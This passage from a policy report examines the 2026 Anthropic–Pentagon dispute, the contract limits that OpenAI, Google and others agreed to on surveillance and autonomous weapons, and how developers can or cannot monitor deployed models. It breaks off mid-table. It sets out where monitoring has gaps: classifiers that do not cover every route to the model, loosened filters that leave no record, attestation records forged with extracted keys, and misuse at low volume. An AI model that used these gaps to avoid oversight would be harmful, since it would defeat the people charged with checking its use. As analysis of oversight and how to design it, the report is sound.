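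The policy always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes fully autonomous weapons as ones that select and engage targets with no human in the loop (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026). (The Department of War has been a second official name for the Defense Department since September 2025.) Both bans were purely contractual, since Anthropic had no access to the model on the department's systems.

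### How the talks broke down

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. From 4 December, Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses.

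The Department of War (2026) made this demand general policy on 9 January, in an AI strategy memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". After that, Michael had little room to grant Anthropic an exception.

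Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February and pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

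The sides kept negotiating until the last day. The Pentagon had offered to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous killing, but with qualifiers such as "as appropriate", according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted in Briefly's *Inside Anthropic's Killer-Robot Dispute With the Pentagon*. The Atlantic's article of the same title attributes the final break to a dispute over bulk data. On the Friday afternoon, Anthropic learned that the Pentagon still wanted to use Claude to analyse data collected from Americans, and refused. The data could include search histories, GPS records and card payments.

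President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Yet on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here," which suggests that they had only small differences left over the wording.

### Each side's reasons

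The Pentagon mainly argued that commanders who answer to an elected government should decide how to fight, within the law. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that officials said operations unfold in "grey zones" where a company's conditions could get in the way. As an example, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. An officer facing a night attack by drones could hardly do that. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage policy.

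Michael was also troubled that an Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. In an interview with Pirate Wires (2026), Michael partly blamed Biden-era officials, who he felt had signed the first Anthropic deals without paying enough attention.

Anthropic had a different reason for each ban. On weapons, Amodei wrote that fully autonomous systems might prove critical to national defence, but that today's models make too many mistakes to run them. He offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve the models, but says it didn't accept.

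He was concerned that surveillance law is out of date. US agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. One such record reveals little, but a model can combine millions of them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. An "any lawful use" clause does not prevent this, because the practice is lawful.

The Pentagon's case is much stronger on weapons than on surveillance. Combat decisions may have to be made in seconds, while questions about a database of Americans' card payments are not urgent. Just Security also notes that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, so an officer could breach a ban without knowing it. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help it switch. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the solution was to cancel the contract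 and that going further was an escalation.

### OpenAI's contract, sentence by sentence

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no use for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It then quotes what it calls the relevant contract language, which is narrower than the red lines.

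The quoted text begins by letting the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", if the use fits the law, the military's "operational requirements" and established safety and oversight protocols. Any legal use is therefore allowed unless a later sentence rules it out, and the developer loses its usual power to forbid legal uses through its usage policy. The limit to lawful purposes adds little protection because illegal uses were already illegal, though a breach would let OpenAI end the contract. The military decides its own operational requirements, and the published text doesn't name the protocols.

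The Pentagon may not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the limit depends on what those rules require. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren points out that no law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons (Warren, 2026). That leaves Pentagon policy, chiefly Directive 3000.09 (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023), which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

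Judgment is a looser standard than control. An officer who sends a weapon into an area, knowing it will pick its own target there, has arguably exercised judgment without controlling the attack. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that the ban covers few cases or none. OpenAI would answer that both sides plainly had the directive in mind, and a court might agree, but the contract would have been much safer if it had used the directive's word, "judgment".

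The word "independently" leaves another gap. If a model ranks 40 targets and an officer approves each one with a click, the model hasn't directed anything independently. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a "five-second rule" to keep such approvals from becoming automatic. At five seconds each, the officer would still get through all 40 in under four minutes. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* reports that Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, worries less about killer drones than about generals who trust their dashboards too much.

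The same sentence bars the system from taking over other "high-stakes decisions" only if existing rules require a person to approve them. OpenAI's red line on automated decisions has no such condition. If no rule requires a person to approve a decision, the published text lets the Pentagon automate it.

The next sentence cites Directive 3000.09, dated 25 January 2023, and requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before anyone deploys AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. This sets conditions for using AI in weapons but doesn't forbid it. It may also be a weak safety requirement, because NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive has no specific testing protocols for the new technology.

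Three sentences cover information about people:

- In intelligence work, the Pentagon must handle "private information" in line with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and with two surveillance and security statutes, Executive Order 12333 and its own directives. It had to do all this anyway.
- It may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of such information about US persons, a category that mainly covers citizens and permanent residents. A programme that watched a whole city under a written procedure would have a constraint, so it might pass.
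- It may not use the system for domestic law enforcement except as permitted by law, including the Posse Comitatus Act, which generally keeps the armed forces out of policing. This also restates an existing duty.

None of this clearly covered records that the government buys from data brokers, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted.

### The changes of 2 March

OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences to their contract three days after signing it. The first forbids the Pentagon to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. Under the second, this ban covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

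This was a real improvement, because it forbids something that Amodei says the law allows. It also comes close to what Anthropic reportedly failed to get on the final Friday. Warren asked Hegseth whether the department had offered other companies terms that it hadn't offered Anthropic.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may not cover information the government picks up while looking for something else. An agency that monitors a foreigner's messages also collects replies from Americans. Searching those replies for an American by name would probably count as deliberate. Bulk analysis is harder to classify. Suppose an analyst gives the model a purchased set of phone locations without names and asks for unusual travel patterns, and it returns 200 phones, most of which belong to Americans. The Pentagon could say it hadn't set out to track any of them, although a phone's location at night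 usually reveals where its owner lives.

Both sentences cover only US persons and nationals, so they don't protect a foreign student in Boston. The opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", most naturally mean that the ban fits with the law, but a lawyer could argue that they limit the ban to what the law already requires.

OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Neither of the added sentences contains that promise. The promise probably doesn't cover OpenAI models that agencies get from other suppliers, such as those in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud.

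### Would a change in the law loosen the limits?

OpenAI argues that the Pentagon would have to keep to today's standards even if the rules changed, because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". The published text only partly supports this.

| Limit | What it rests on | Who could loosen it without OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons | Law, regulation or Pentagon policy that requires human control | The Pentagon, by changing its policy |
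| Testing before AI goes into weapons | The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 | Probably nobody |
| Handling of private information | The Constitution, statutes, an executive order and Pentagon directives | Congress, the president or the Pentagon, depending on the rule |
| No domestic law enforcement | The Posse Comitatus Act and other law | Congress |
| No intentional domestic surveillance | The contract's own words | Probably nobody |

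Only the directive has a full date, and only in the sentence on testing. The years 1947 and 1978 are part of the two statutes' usual names. Congress has amended the 1978 act many times, and a reader would not take the contract to mean the original version. "Applicable" law ordinarily means the law that applies when somebody acts. An unpublished clause might fix all these rules as they stood in February 2026, but it would be odd for OpenAI to leave out the sentence that proved its point.

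The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. If a new version no longer required human judgment for some class of weapon, OpenAI's contract would still require testing under the 2023 version, but its ban on AI independently directing weapons would probably no longer cover that class.

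Tying the ban to the law can also make it stricter. If Congress were to require human control of a particular weapon, the ban in OpenAI's contract would extend to it without renegotiation. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

NSPM-11 weakens the position of any developer that wants to set its own limits on use. It bars companies from being able to "prevent use of" an AI system that US forces depend on, and requires agencies to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against the policy. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, which is hard to reconcile with that ban because a filter that refuses a lawful military request prevents use of the system.

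### Does a weapon need the model on board?

OpenAI also limits use by controlling where the model runs. The Pentagon can reach it only through the cloud, and OpenAI won't put it on edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI concludes that the deployment can't power fully autonomous weapons, because "this would require edge deployment".

Keeping a large model in a data centre does not prevent its use in an autonomous weapon. A drone can send a picture to the data centre by radio or satellite, and the model can identify a vehicle as a target and send back an instruction. A small program on the drone can then steer it to the vehicle. If no person approves the choice of target, the combined system selects and attacks targets on its own.

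Delay rules out some of these uses. A large model may take a few seconds to answer, which is far too slow for shooting down a missile. But a drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 80 metres in three seconds, which matters little if it is circling a parked convoy. Jamming is a bigger obstacle, since a drone that loses its connection can't consult the model. That is a good reason to put some software on board, but the cloud model could still choose the target before the connection fails.

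Anthropic had already rejected a similar compromise. According to Hvylya, relaying The Atlantic, the company reasoned that the line between cloud and edge was "less a wall and more of a gradient". Networks can link drones on the battlefield to cloud data centres, and commanders will want to keep them connected to the most powerful models. CSIS goes further and argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as part of an autonomous weapon.

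Models in data centres already help choose targets. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces used Claude for "target identification" in the bombing of Iran. This shows that a model can inform a lethal decision while running far from the weapon, though it doesn't show that US forces attacked without human approval.

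Cloud-only deployment rules out a disconnected weapon with OpenAI's model inside it. It also keeps the model on servers where OpenAI can run classifiers and its cleared staff may notice misuse, which would be impossible on a drone. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the contract, but the critics are right on the narrow claim about edge deployment.

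### What Google, xAI and others accepted

In late April 2026, Google agreed to classified use of Gemini. The Next Web reports that the terms allow "any lawful government purpose", and that more than 580 employees signed a letter against such a deal the day before Google confirmed it. The contract isn't public, but The Information obtained some of its wording.

According to those reports, the parties agree that Gemini is not meant for, and "should not be used" for, mass surveillance inside the US or autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human oversight and control. Unlike OpenAI's published clauses, the text explicitly mentions target selection, but it is weaker in other respects. "Should not" reads more like advice than a prohibition, and the oversight condition may apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If so, the text would allow mass surveillance of Americans with appropriate human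 oversight.

eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* adds that Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google says it remains committed to the principle that AI should not be used for either purpose without appropriate human oversight.

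Google can still limit the use of its technology by choosing which projects to join. Tom's Hardware reports that Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. That decision probably did more than the clause does to keep Google's engineers from working on autonomous weapons, but it doesn't stop the Pentagon from trying Gemini for similar work.

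xAI made a deal for classified use of Grok in February, before OpenAI did. Its wording is unpublished, but it very likely accepted all lawful uses, since Hegseth's memorandum already required that. For the eight companies in the May announcement, Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives the purpose as "lawful operational use", and Oracle (2026) describes its own agreement as covering "lawful use". Warren asked Hegseth for the full terms by 20 July, and whether OpenAI's wording on 1 May was still the same as in February.

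| Developer | General permission | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until its removal | Wider than for commercial customers | No mass surveillance | No lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance | No independent direction where rules require human control |
| Google, as reported | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not", without appropriate oversight | "Should not", without appropriate oversight |
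| xAI | Not published | Not published | Not published |

The Intercept sued for the contracts and received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The released xAI and Google documents have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, which may include one.

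One released document contains a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the document is labelled version P00003 of OpenAI's contract, and that both sides signed a paper on 6 February accepting a version with that number. OpenAI says the document was an early draft, that it rejected the language, and that the signed contract doesn't include it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, because a draft and a final version could have the same number. But the request shows that the Pentagon wanted the model to refuse less often, as well as looser written limits.

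OpenAI hasn't published any changes to the wording since 2 March. In September it told The Intercept that its signed agreement allows "no use of OpenAI technology" for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems or high-stakes automated decisions. This statement repeats the language of the red lines but omits the conditions in the published clauses. Those conditions may matter more as the Pentagon expands its work on autonomous weapons. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials were moving ahead with the new command, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

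## What the developer can see after deployment

A ban on using a model for surveillance or weapons is easier to enforce if the developer can see how the customer uses the model. On an ordinary cloud service, the developer or the host often can. According to Google documentation quoted by IntuitionLabs, Google's cloud service logs "all prompts and responses" for certain advanced models, including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable 5. Google keeps these logs for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse, and customers may not be able to opt out.

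When the model runs in the customer's building or on a classified network, any record of its use usually stays there. The developer has to rely on other sources, and few of them help detect both misuse and theft. Misuse is visible mainly in the text of prompts and answers, but someone who copies the weights may never send a prompt.

| Source | What it records | Who can usually read it | Does it reveal misuse? | Does it reveal theft of weights? |
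|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt logs | Questions and answers | Customer | Yes, if somebody reads them | No |
| Misuse classifiers | A score or refusal for each prompt | Whoever runs the classifier | Often | No |
| Billing and usage counts | Requests, users, amount of text | Customer; also the vendor, if connected | Only as unusual volume | No |
| Attestation records | Which software the machine is running | Whoever runs the check | No | Some failed attempts |
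| On-site or cleared staff | What they happen to see | Their employer, within secrecy rules | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Audits | Copies and licence use at one time | Developer or its auditor | Rarely | Forgotten copies more than hidden ones |
| Customer's reports | What the customer finds and discloses | Developer | If the customer is willing | If the customer is willing |

### Prompt logs in commercial products

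Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud links Gemini Enterprise logs to BigQuery*, describes how detailed a prompt log can be. Companies that use Gemini Enterprise in Google's ordinary cloud can send its records to a data warehouse, with separate tables for prompts, answers, user activity and two kinds of audit log. An administrator could then look up everything one employee had asked over several weeks. These records, which belong to the customer, are the best evidence of misuse anyone is likely to have.

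Google publishes less about what its on-premises products log, and they may log less. Google Cloud says logging is always on for the connected version of Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud (GDC). The customer reads the logs in Google's online console, so they leave the site. Google doesn't specify whether they contain the text of prompts. A customer can test this by sending a prompt that contains an invented word and searching the logs for it. If the word turns up, prompts are leaving the site. If it doesn't, that shows only that the text isn't in the logs the customer can see.

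The air-gapped version keeps its logs and measurements on the installation. By default, it stores operational logs for 30 days and audit logs for 400, but customers can change these periods. Google's staff operate Gemini behind the air gap and may be able to read some of these records, but at a classified site the customer's security officers decide what those staff can take out.

In AWS AI Factories, any prompt log belongs to the customer, since Amazon promises that model providers have no access to customer content. AWS automatically checks Bedrock traffic for abuse in its public cloud. It could do the same in an AI Factory without breaking Amazon's promise, by having a classifier inside the protected servers score each prompt and discard the text. Amazon does not say in its announcement whether AWS does this on customers' premises, or whether Anthropic would be told about a bad score.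 A buyer should ask both questions, since the answers also determine whether it could lose its account over a false alarm.

### Counting tokens

Google publishes a list of the measurements that connected Gemini sends out. They include the numbers of successful requests, unique users, and input and output tokens, the time each answer takes, and each GPU's temperature, power use and memory activity. None of the listed measurements includes prompt text. Google hosts the monitoring service that receives them, so it can presumably read them, as the customer can.

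These figures are good for billing and for finding broken machines, but they are poor evidence of misuse. Suppose a site that normally handles 10,000 requests a day handles 200,000 a day for a week, all at night. Somebody may be collecting answers to train an imitation of the model, which most licences forbid, or the customer may be summarising its archive, as it bought the model to do. Google could see the jump and ask about it, but would have only the customer's answer to explain it.

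Low-volume misuse doesn't show up. The list has a counter for failed responses but no separate one for refusals on safety grounds, so if the model declines to help with a crime, the system probably counts that as a successful request.

Google doesn't routinely receive even usage totals from an air-gapped installation. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* says the installation computes its own bill, so consumption doesn't appear in Google's cloud console. Google Cloud's *Access Billing reports* says users can see costs on dashboards in the installation's own console once an administrator in their organisation gives them permission. Google needs to know the amount to send an invoice, so somebody presumably takes a total out of the installation.

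Attestation records show Google that a connected server is running approved software, and a failed check could be the first sign that an administrator has tampered with the server. The records don't include what users ask. A clean record also doesn't prove that the weights are safe, because an attacker who extracts an attestation key can forge the record. *TEE.fail* demonstrates such an extraction.

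### Claude Gov's risk scores

The best evidence about monitoring on defence networks comes from Anthropic's lawsuit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California says in its order of 27 August 2026 that the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene.

Claude Gov has a much weaker version, a monitoring safeguard that estimates how likely prompts are to involve harm and records the estimates as risk scores. The safeguard can't block a request or change the model's behaviour, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. The court found that Anthropic "does not have direct visibility" into how the Pentagon uses the model. It called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

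The scores could still be useful to the Pentagon. An official with access to a million scored prompts could sort them by score and read the top hundred in an afternoon. The court doesn't say who, if anyone, does this, and if nobody does, the safeguard only stores scores.

These findings rest on Anthropic's own statements, and Anthropic had a reason to stress how little it could see. The government had justified the supply-chain-risk designation partly by arguing that the company might interfere with Claude during a war, so evidence that Anthropic couldn't see Claude after deployment helped its case. But the government runs the networks in question and didn't contradict the account, though it had good reason to if the account was wrong. Axios' *Anthropic* reports that the company also told a federal appeals court in April that it had no visibility into Claude after deployment.

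On 28 February, during the war with Iran, a missile strike killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in Minab. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amodei told Bloomberg he didn't know what role Claude had played: "We don't know exactly how these models were used." He also said the use didn't violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

Amodei could know that the Pentagon's procedures called for a human decision, but not whether an officer had examined this target or for how long. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours using a platform that runs Claude, an average of one every 86 seconds, although many officers would have been working in parallel. A log of how long each officer spent on each target would show whether the human decision was more than a formality, but Anthropic can't see such a log if the Pentagon has one.

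Anthropic's only other way to learn about its customers' work was to ask. But after an executive asked a supplier about one operation, Michael's memo listed the question among the reasons Anthropic had become a greater risk. Other developers will probably be slower to ask as a result.

### What OpenAI's verification would require

OpenAI makes a much stronger claim about its own deployment, saying that its architecture will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed, including running and updating classifiers". It also says that cleared engineers will work with the government and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". OpenAI contrasts this approach with that of other developers, which it says have relied mainly on usage policies. The court's findings on Claude Gov support that contrast, at least for Anthropic.

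The plan is technically possible because a classifier can run on an isolated network as well as anywhere else. But OpenAI can't verify anything with the classifier unless several other conditions are met.

A classifier covers all use of a model only if every route to the model passes through it. OpenAI doesn't name the cloud it uses for its Pentagon agreement. Its models also reach classified users through Microsoft's Top Secret cloud and the Venado supercomputer, and the classifiers that cover the Pentagon agreement may not cover either of those routes.

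The classifier also needs facts that aren't in the prompt. A purchased table of phone locations may not show which phones belong to Americans. If an officer asks the model to rank vehicles, the prompt doesn't show whether a person will approve each strike. OpenAI says the agreement excludes intelligence agencies, but Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, asks what would stop those agencies from having another unit run a task for them. To the classifier, that task would look like an ordinary request from a permitted user.

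Someone then has to define what counts as a violation. Laperruque points out that the government has long used "surveillance" to mean collecting information, not searching data it already holds. On that definition, an analyst who looks up an American in a purchased database isn't doing surveillance. The contract's word "deliberate" leaves similar room for dispute over bulk purchases, and Laperruque cites location data that the military bought from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. OpenAI could program its classifier to flag searches of such data, but the Pentagon could reply that the contract allows them.

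OpenAI also needs enough people with clearances to read what the classifier flags. Take a hypothetical network with a million prompts a day, of which 100 cross a red line. A good classifier might catch 90 of those and wrongly flag one in every thousand harmless prompts, or about 1,000 more, so only about one flag in twelve would be a real violation. At five minutes each, the day's flags would take about 90 hours to read, or full-time work for eleven or twelve people. OpenAI could raise the threshold to reduce the number of flags, but the classifier would then miss more violations.

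Staff can carry a new version of the classifier into the network, as they do with other software, but improving it is harder than on a public service. Engineers need examples of what the old version missed, and those examples are classified. Either cleared engineers do the work inside the network, or their colleagues outside train the classifier on invented cases, which may not resemble the real ones.

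Detecting a forbidden use helps only if it leads to action. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) asks which provision prevails if OpenAI's safety stack blocks a use that the contract's "lawful purposes" clause allows. She thinks technical controls may be the most meaningful protection in the deal, because they can stop a forbidden use as it happens, whereas a contract dispute takes months or years. But she quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped the government would keep working with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

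### Evidence since the agreement

Little public evidence supports the verification claim. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) noted in March that OpenAI hadn't explained what its safety stack consisted of or how a group of technical experts could oversee a department with more than 2 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees. A spokesperson answered the reporters' questions with links to Altman's earlier posts.

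The contracts that The Intercept obtained in September confirm part of the account. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February provides for company engineers inside the military, who can go to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run operations. Their stated job is to help government employees install and use the system, not to oversee its use. They would be well placed to notice misuse, but an engineer whose task is to make a command's project succeed may be reluctant to report it.

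The amendment's redacted "System Oversight" section could contain the powers OpenAI describes. Biddle reports that the government also blacked out the text under a heading on testing and refining OpenAI's "Mission Models", the models for national security work. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any count of prompts flagged, requests refused or violations found. OpenAI's claim may well be true, but outsiders have no more evidence for it now than they had in March.

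Google's written terms are weaker because, according to Axios, it agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Loosening a filter makes the model refuse fewer requests, and it can also remove the record of some requests, because those that no longer trigger the filter are no longer flagged.

### What cleared staff may tell their colleagues

Suppose one of OpenAI's cleared engineers sees an analyst using the model to track Americans. The engineer may discuss this only with people who hold the right clearance and need the information for their work, and only in an approved place. Telling anyone else could be a crime, even if that person runs OpenAI's safety team.

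The engineer can probably still report a problem to a senior manager, since a company with a facility clearance has cleared senior managers, but the government must accept that the manager needs to know. The engineer can also tell uncleared colleagues anything that isn't classified, such as that the classifier performs badly on long documents. The government decides whether a statement like "we found a violation in March" is classified, even though it is the party accused of the violation.

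If OpenAI then wanted to end the contract, its managers would have to justify the decision to directors who might not be cleared to hear the reason. A court could hear classified evidence, but the process would be slow and mostly closed to the public.

Official channels such as an inspector general can receive classified complaints, but they exist mainly to deal with illegality, waste and abuse. They might not pursue a use that broke OpenAI's contract but no law. It is also unclear whether anyone would complain. An engineer employed by a supplier has less standing than a general, and a former Pentagon official who worked on military AI asked The Intercept whether even a one-star general could raise such a problem without the defence secretary "moving them around".

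A contract could solve part of this by requiring a monthly unclassified statement, in fixed wording, that discloses only whether the cleared reviewers had found a breach. The company's leaders would then know when to start asking questions through proper channels. If OpenAI's redacted section contains such a clause, it would be more useful than the engineers' presence alone.

Staff at commercial sites have fewer legal restrictions, but they see less. An AWS technician in a bank's server room can notice an opened rack or a strange device on a cable, so technicians are more useful against theft than misuse. They report to AWS, which has to tell Anthropic only if their private contract requires it.

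Audits and customer reports add little information about misuse. The audit clauses in Mistral's and Cohere's licences mainly cover licence compliance. A customer may report a stolen file because the theft harms the customer too, but it has much less reason to report that its own managers used the model in ways they promised not to.

### One analyst, four arrangements

An analyst with a valid login, whose job is to search financial and travel records, might also ask the model 120 times over three months to build profiles of journalists, which the usage policy forbids. If the site handles 10,000 requests a day, those are 120 of about 900,000 requests, and each looks much like the analyst's normal work.

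| Arrangement | Record of the misuse | Who could notice | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated cloud region | The agency's logs; risk scores, if the model produces them | Agency supervisors; the developer's cleared staff, if they have access | The agency can withdraw the login; the developer can object or end the contract |
| Vendor-run installation | The customer's application log, if switched on; possibly AWS's automatic checks | The customer's compliance team | The customer can dismiss the analyst; AWS can suspend the account if it finds out |
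| Sealed appliance | Local logs if air-gapped; usage counts and possibly prompts if connected | The customer; perhaps Google's operators at an air-gapped site | The customer can withdraw the login; Google can object if it finds out |
| Customer-run licence | Whatever the customer chose to keep | The customer | The customer can discipline the analyst; the developer can end the licence if it finds out |

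In every row, the customer is the most likely to notice, and it has good reason to care if the analyst is acting alone. A supervisor might query the log for names that don't match any open case. But if an air-gapped GDC system keeps prompts in its operational logs and the supervisor looks at the end of the third month, the prompts from the first two months will already have been deleted under the standard 30-day limit. The audit logs will remain, but they usually record who did what and when, without the full text.

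The developer is unlikely to notice what the analyst is doing. On connected Gemini, Google's count would rise by between one and two requests a day, with no new users. Anthropic would see nothing from an AI Factory unless AWS passed on a warning. Under a customer-run licence, Mistral would find out only from a whistleblower or press reports.

If the analyst's superiors had ordered the profiles, the logs would be the same, but the people who can read the logs would already know about them. In a dedicated region, the developer's cleared staff might still object. In the other three arrangements, the developer would probably never find out unless an automatic check reported to someone outside the customer's organisation.

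### Checks that would keep the prompts private

One design would let the developer check compliance without reading any prompts. The customer and developer agree on a classifier and a short list of numbers it may report. The classifier runs in the same protected memory as the model, so every prompt has to pass through it and nobody can read the text. It counts the prompts that fall into forbidden categories. Once a month the hardware signs the totals, together with a serial number and proof of which software produced them. A customer official reviews the report before it goes to the developer. The developer checks the signature, and a gap in the serial numbers shows that the customer has withheld a month's report.

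The main weakness is that monthly totals can hide small-scale misuse. The analyst in the example makes about 40 forbidden requests a month. If the classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand of the site's 300,000 monthly prompts, the usual total is 300. Catching 36 of the analyst's 40 requests would raise it to 336, an increase that could easily be chance. A ministry that profiled 5,000 people a month would stand out. The method is therefore suited to detecting large official programmes, which are also what the red lines on mass surveillance cover.

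The customer would also object that a sudden rise in one category could reveal to an enemy that an operation was about to start. Delaying the reports and rounding the numbers would reduce this risk, or the hardware could report only whether a total had passed an agreed limit. The developer would have to accept that a customer able to extract attestation keys could forge the whole report.

No vendor seems to sell a product that gives the developer signed misuse totals, although most of the parts for one exist. Google runs Gemini in protected memory and exports signed evidence of its software, along with plain usage counts. Claude Gov scores prompts for risk.

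Research has gone further on related problems. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system in which Claude groups very large numbers of conversations by subject so that staff can see patterns without reading the raw text. Anthropic built and uses Clio, but on conversations it already holds. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype called Attestable Audits, which runs safety tests on a model inside protected hardware so that the model's owner and the auditor can keep their material secret from each other. It checks how a model behaves in tests, not how a customer uses it.

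Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the need to trust the hardware. They let one party prove mathematically, without revealing the data, that it has carried out a computation correctly. A customer could in principle prove that it had run the agreed classifier on a sealed log and got a certain total. But generating the proofs takes a lot of computation. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in 2024 that proving a single run of a 13-billion-weight model took just under 15 minutes. A small classifier would take much less time, but 10,000 proofs a day would still require substantial computing. The proof also wouldn't show that the log was complete.

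Alternatively, an independent auditor with a clearance, trusted by both sides, could read prompts on site and give the developer an agreed one-line conclusion. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that independent assessments would serve the public better than AI companies' own claims about their risks. The same reasoning applies to a customer's claims about how it uses the model. No published contract terms yet provide for such an auditor of military use.

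An auditor who read prompts at random would probably find nothing. A random sample of 300 from the example's 900,000 prompts has about a 4% chance of including even one of the analyst's 120. Reading the 300 prompts with the highest risk scores would work far better, if the scores are any good. The Pentagon had such scores for Claude Gov, so such an audit would have needed the Pentagon's permission but little new software.

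## Updating a deployed model, switching it off and ending the licence

A developer that learns of misuse or theft can complain to the customer, but the complaint has more force if the developer can also change the model or switch it off. How much it can do so after deployment depends on who operates the machines and whether those machines are connected to outside networks. In 2026 the Pentagon argued that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a war, and two courts reached opposite results.

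### What an update replaces

A model's weights stay the same after training ends. To improve Claude, Anthropic trains a new model, and someone installs it in place of the old one. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted Anthropic's evidence that Claude can't receive updates the way ordinary software does.

The software around the weights is easier to change. It includes the serving program, the classifiers that screen requests, and the system prompt (instructions given to the model before each conversation). Even if the weights stay the same, a new classifier could block requests that the model answered the day before. A customer who wants stable behaviour therefore needs a say over changes to all of these parts, which a clause that fixes only the model's version number won't provide.

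The developer can also pressure a customer by withholding updates, which it can do in any arrangement without touching the machine. The old model still works, but over months it falls behind the models the customer's rivals use. Withholding a security patch for the serving program can do harm within days once attackers know about the flaw.

### Who has to agree

No vendor publishes a full list of its powers over a deployed model, so the table is partly inference from how each system works.

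| Arrangement | Who installs a new version | Who must agree to it | Can the supplier switch the model off remotely? | Who deletes the weights |
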